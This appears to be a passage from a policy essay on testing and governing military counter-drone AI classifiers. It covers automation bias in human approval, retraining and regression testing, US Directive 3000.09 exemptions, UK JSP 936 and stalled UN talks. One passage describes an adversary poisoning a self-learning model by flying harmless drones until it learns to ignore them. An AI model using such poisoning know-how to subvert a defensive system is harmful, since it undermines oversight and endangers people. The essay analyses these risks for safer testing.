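US policy now emphasises the risk of delay. Vincent (2026), in *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*, reports that US Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told officials in a memo of 5 November to record any delay or denial of a request to use counter-drone capabilities as a "risk of inaction" and report it to the Pentagon's counter-drone task force. These records could expose restrictions that nobody has justified. But if a force counted refusals without also counting wrong engagements, its officials would have a reason to approve untested uses, so both kinds of error should go in the same record.

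### Does human approval work as a safeguard?

Many limits rely on a person to approve a shot or be ready to stop one. Hawley doubts that people can do this reliably. An Army general described the job of supervising an automatic system as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic." The operator has little to do for long periods, then must understand a complicated situation almost immediately.

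Automation also gives operators less of the practice they would need to take over from the system. They become slower to notice faults, and long periods of success make them less likely to check for them. According to Hawley, simulators help only partly, because it is difficult to train for the extreme situations in which human judgement matters most. He concludes that an automated system with a poorly trained crew is in practice fully automatic.

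After 2003, the Army increased oversight of engagement decisions and taught crews to question the software's labels. But it did not substantially lengthen training, and operators still left their posts before they became truly proficient. In tests of later Patriot software, errors like those of 2003 continued to occur, particularly when events did not follow the script. An unfamiliar threat class is one such event, so an operator's approval may be the least effective check when the model is also least reliable.

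Hawley's evidence comes from decades of closely observing one system rather than from a controlled experiment, so it does not show how often operators approve wrong labels. It also comes mostly from a highly automated system, and an operator who identifies each drone on camera may do better. Hawley does not oppose automation, and he warns that operators who trust it too little could be overwhelmed by a mass missile attack.

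Requiring operator approval adds little protection unless the operator has evidence independent of the model. Suppose a model labels 2% of friendly tracks hostile. An operator who has a clear camera image and catches 90% of these errors reduces the rate to 0.2%. An operator who sees only the model's label and catches 10% reduces it to 1.8%, and the approval step still adds delay.

Janssens and Middeldorp start from the same human limits but argue that a commander, who cannot review a model's outputs in real time, must be able to trust them "blindly", which makes honest testing before purchase essential. Hawley thinks that crews should build trust gradually from experience and adjust it to the situation. Hawley's position is safer for a new threat class, because even honest tests on the old classes do not show how the model will perform on the new one.

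A force could use a simulator to measure how well its own crews catch false labels. It could show them recorded tracks, some with false labels, and count how often they approve a wrong shot or reject a right one. A control group would see the same tracks without labels. If the crews who saw labels made more mistakes on the falsely labelled tracks than the control group did, the labels would be misleading them. The false labels should be rare, because a crew that expects one every few minutes will be unusually alert. The US test manual already requires testers to evaluate whether users can recognise and react to unexpected behaviour.

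These measurements will matter more if operators approve fewer individual actions. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report, describes unpublished US targeting doctrine from April 2026. The doctrine includes an expected shift from systems in which a human initiates actions to "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical decisions. Hawley's criticisms apply most directly to the monitoring role described in the doctrine.

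### Logging, retraining and retesting

After an encounter with a new drone, engineers need the raw sensor signal, the model's label and confidence, the software version and the object's confirmed identity. Many units apparently record much less. Vincent (2026), in *AFWERX moves to operationalize counter-drone analytics prototype as unauthorized incursions surge*, reports that US service members deployed as recently as 2025 logged drone sightings in a spreadsheet and turned them into a slide for their commander each day. In one process, someone sent detections away for two months of analysis and received a presentation that was already out of date. Both accounts come from the head of Base Operations, which sells software to replace these methods and so benefits from describing them as poor.

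Monitoring after deployment is uncertain in other programmes too. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) describes a GAO survey of ten officials, each working on a different military AI project. Three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their project after deployment. The ten projects, some at an early stage, are a small share of the Pentagon's more than 300, and the survey was not specifically about counter-drone systems. Still, it shows that recommending monitoring in guidelines does not guarantee that it will happen.

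Once engineers have confirmed recordings of a new drone, they can add a class for it and retrain the model. A few examples may help a lot, as a small number of measured images did in the vehicle experiments. Recordings from Ukraine could provide examples of many attack drones, although another force's radars may record the same drones differently. Engineers also have to keep some flights out of training so that they can test the model fairly.

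A retrained model also needs to pass its old tests again. A missile-defence model could get worse at recognising missiles after engineers add drones, just as Shaya's networks got worse at some vehicle types after training on new images of the others. Running the new version on stored missile recordings is a cheap way to check for this, and the 299-trial rule applies to that check too.

Stored recordings are not enough if the radar's settings have also changed. If engineers make the radar dwell longer on each object to pick up the echoes of rotor blades, it updates its missile tracks less often, and recordings made with the old settings cannot show this. The force would need new missile trials or a simulation checked against real trials.

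Some models could keep learning in service. Homeland Security News Wire's *When Weapons Can Learn, Humans Need to Stay in Control* argues that certification is less reliable for such systems, because they may change after testing and an enemy can manipulate the data they learn from. For example, an enemy might fly harmless drones over a base for weeks until the model learned to ignore them. Releasing fixed versions and testing each one avoids unannounced changes but slows the response to new drones.

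It also lets a unit go back to the previous version if an update fails. That version may be reliable against missiles but have no class for the new drone, so the unit would have to restore its earlier restrictions too.

### What current rules require

Department of Defense Directive 3000.09 defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further operator input. Three senior Pentagon officials must approve such a weapon before formal development, and three must approve it again before fielding. A later version needs both reviews again if its target set, algorithms, environment or expected countermeasures differ "substantially" from those of the approved version. Changing an approved weapon's targets from missiles to small drones would seem to qualify, although the directive does not specify how large a difference must be to count as substantial.

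Most counter-drone defences at bases probably fall under an exemption from this senior review:

| System | Senior review under the 2023 directive? | Testing required? |
|---|---|---|
| Model that identifies drones for a gun, with an operator choosing each target | No | Yes |
| Gun that fires by itself at drones in a sudden or mass attack on a staffed base, with an operator able to stop it | No | Yes |
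| Jammer that acts by itself against drones, using only non-lethal, non-kinetic force | No | Yes |
| Other autonomous weapon with a substantially different target set | Yes, before development and before fielding | Yes |

The exemptions are understandable, because a base under attack cannot wait for a committee's review. But they often allow a force to use a model against a new threat class without a senior official asking whether the old tests still apply. In urgent cases, the Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive the review even for weapons that normally need it.

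The directive requires testing in every case. After a system's first operational tests, any change to it requires appropriate further testing to ensure that critical safety features have not degraded. A new enemy drone does not change the system, so it does not trigger that requirement by itself. It falls under a separate duty to monitor the operational environment for changes that call for more testing. The directive also requires commanders to use weapons consistently with their design, testing and certification. On a plain reading, that restricts the use of a missile-defence model against drones it was not tested on.

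The Department of Defense manual also requires each programme to decide in advance what will trigger new tests after fielding. It covers missile defence and focuses on models that learn from labelled examples, so it suits most of the classifiers discussed here. It sets no minimum number of trials or maximum miss rate for a threat class.

US rules have been changing. In 2025, the Pentagon published two more guides to testing during development, the *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (Department of Defense, 2025) and a guidebook on autonomous systems (Department of Defense, 2025). As of March 2026, the directive's latest update was still that of January 2023 (Congressional Research Service, 2026). On 5 June 2026, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered a new version within 90 days, by 3 September,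 and a review every year. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* notes that the directive previously had no fixed revision cycle.

It is hard to find public confirmation that the Pentagon has issued the new version, so the exemptions and duties above may have changed. The memorandum calls for faster adoption of AI and the removal of unnecessary barriers, but also for rigorous testing. It defines robustness as maintaining performance in varied circumstances, including outside intended operating conditions. US Senator Gallego (2026) warned in a letter to Hegseth that a rapid update could put service members and allies at risk, and asked what would offset any shortening of tests. A yearly review could help the rules keep up with new drones, provided it is not used to cut testing.

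Under JSP 936, a model's requirements must describe its operating context, including how the training and test data are distributed. Where possible, a separate team should verify the model on separately collected data that includes cases inside, at the edge of and outside its intended conditions. For a model meant to identify quadcopters, the outside cases could include fixed-wing drones. JSP 936 also advises developers to consider giving rare classes extra weight in the training data and to use sensors like those on the final system. Users must take part in testing after any retraining.

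The document requires a description of the operating context but only recommends tests outside that context. A cover note calls the document an "ideal end state" and tells teams that cannot yet comply to understand the risk and plan how to comply. In 2025, the Ministry of Defence described the document as its principal policy framework for adopting AI. It is to be reviewed at least every two years, so a review was due by November 2026.

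Allies face another problem when they share models. JSP 936 requires British officials to satisfy themselves that foreign-developed AI meets British policy, which could be difficult if the supplier will not disclose its training data. The Ministry of Defence calls NATO's Principles of Responsible Use for AI in Defence closely aligned with its own. In late 2024, a NATO review board was still developing a certification standard to put responsible AI into practice. A standard that required test results for each threat class would be more useful to a buyer than shared principles, because allies who agree that a model should be reliable may still have tested it on different drones.

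No binding international rule limits the use of a model against threats it was not validated on. Mother Jones' *We Like War Too Much to Agree on Autonomous Weapon Regulations* (2026) reports that UN talks in Geneva in November ended with an agreement to spend two more years on proposals, which may turn out to be optional. Nearly 100 countries had wanted binding rules quickly, but arms producers including the United States, Israel and Russia objected. For now, a force that wants a separate test for each new drone class will usually have to write that requirement into its own contracts and firing rules.
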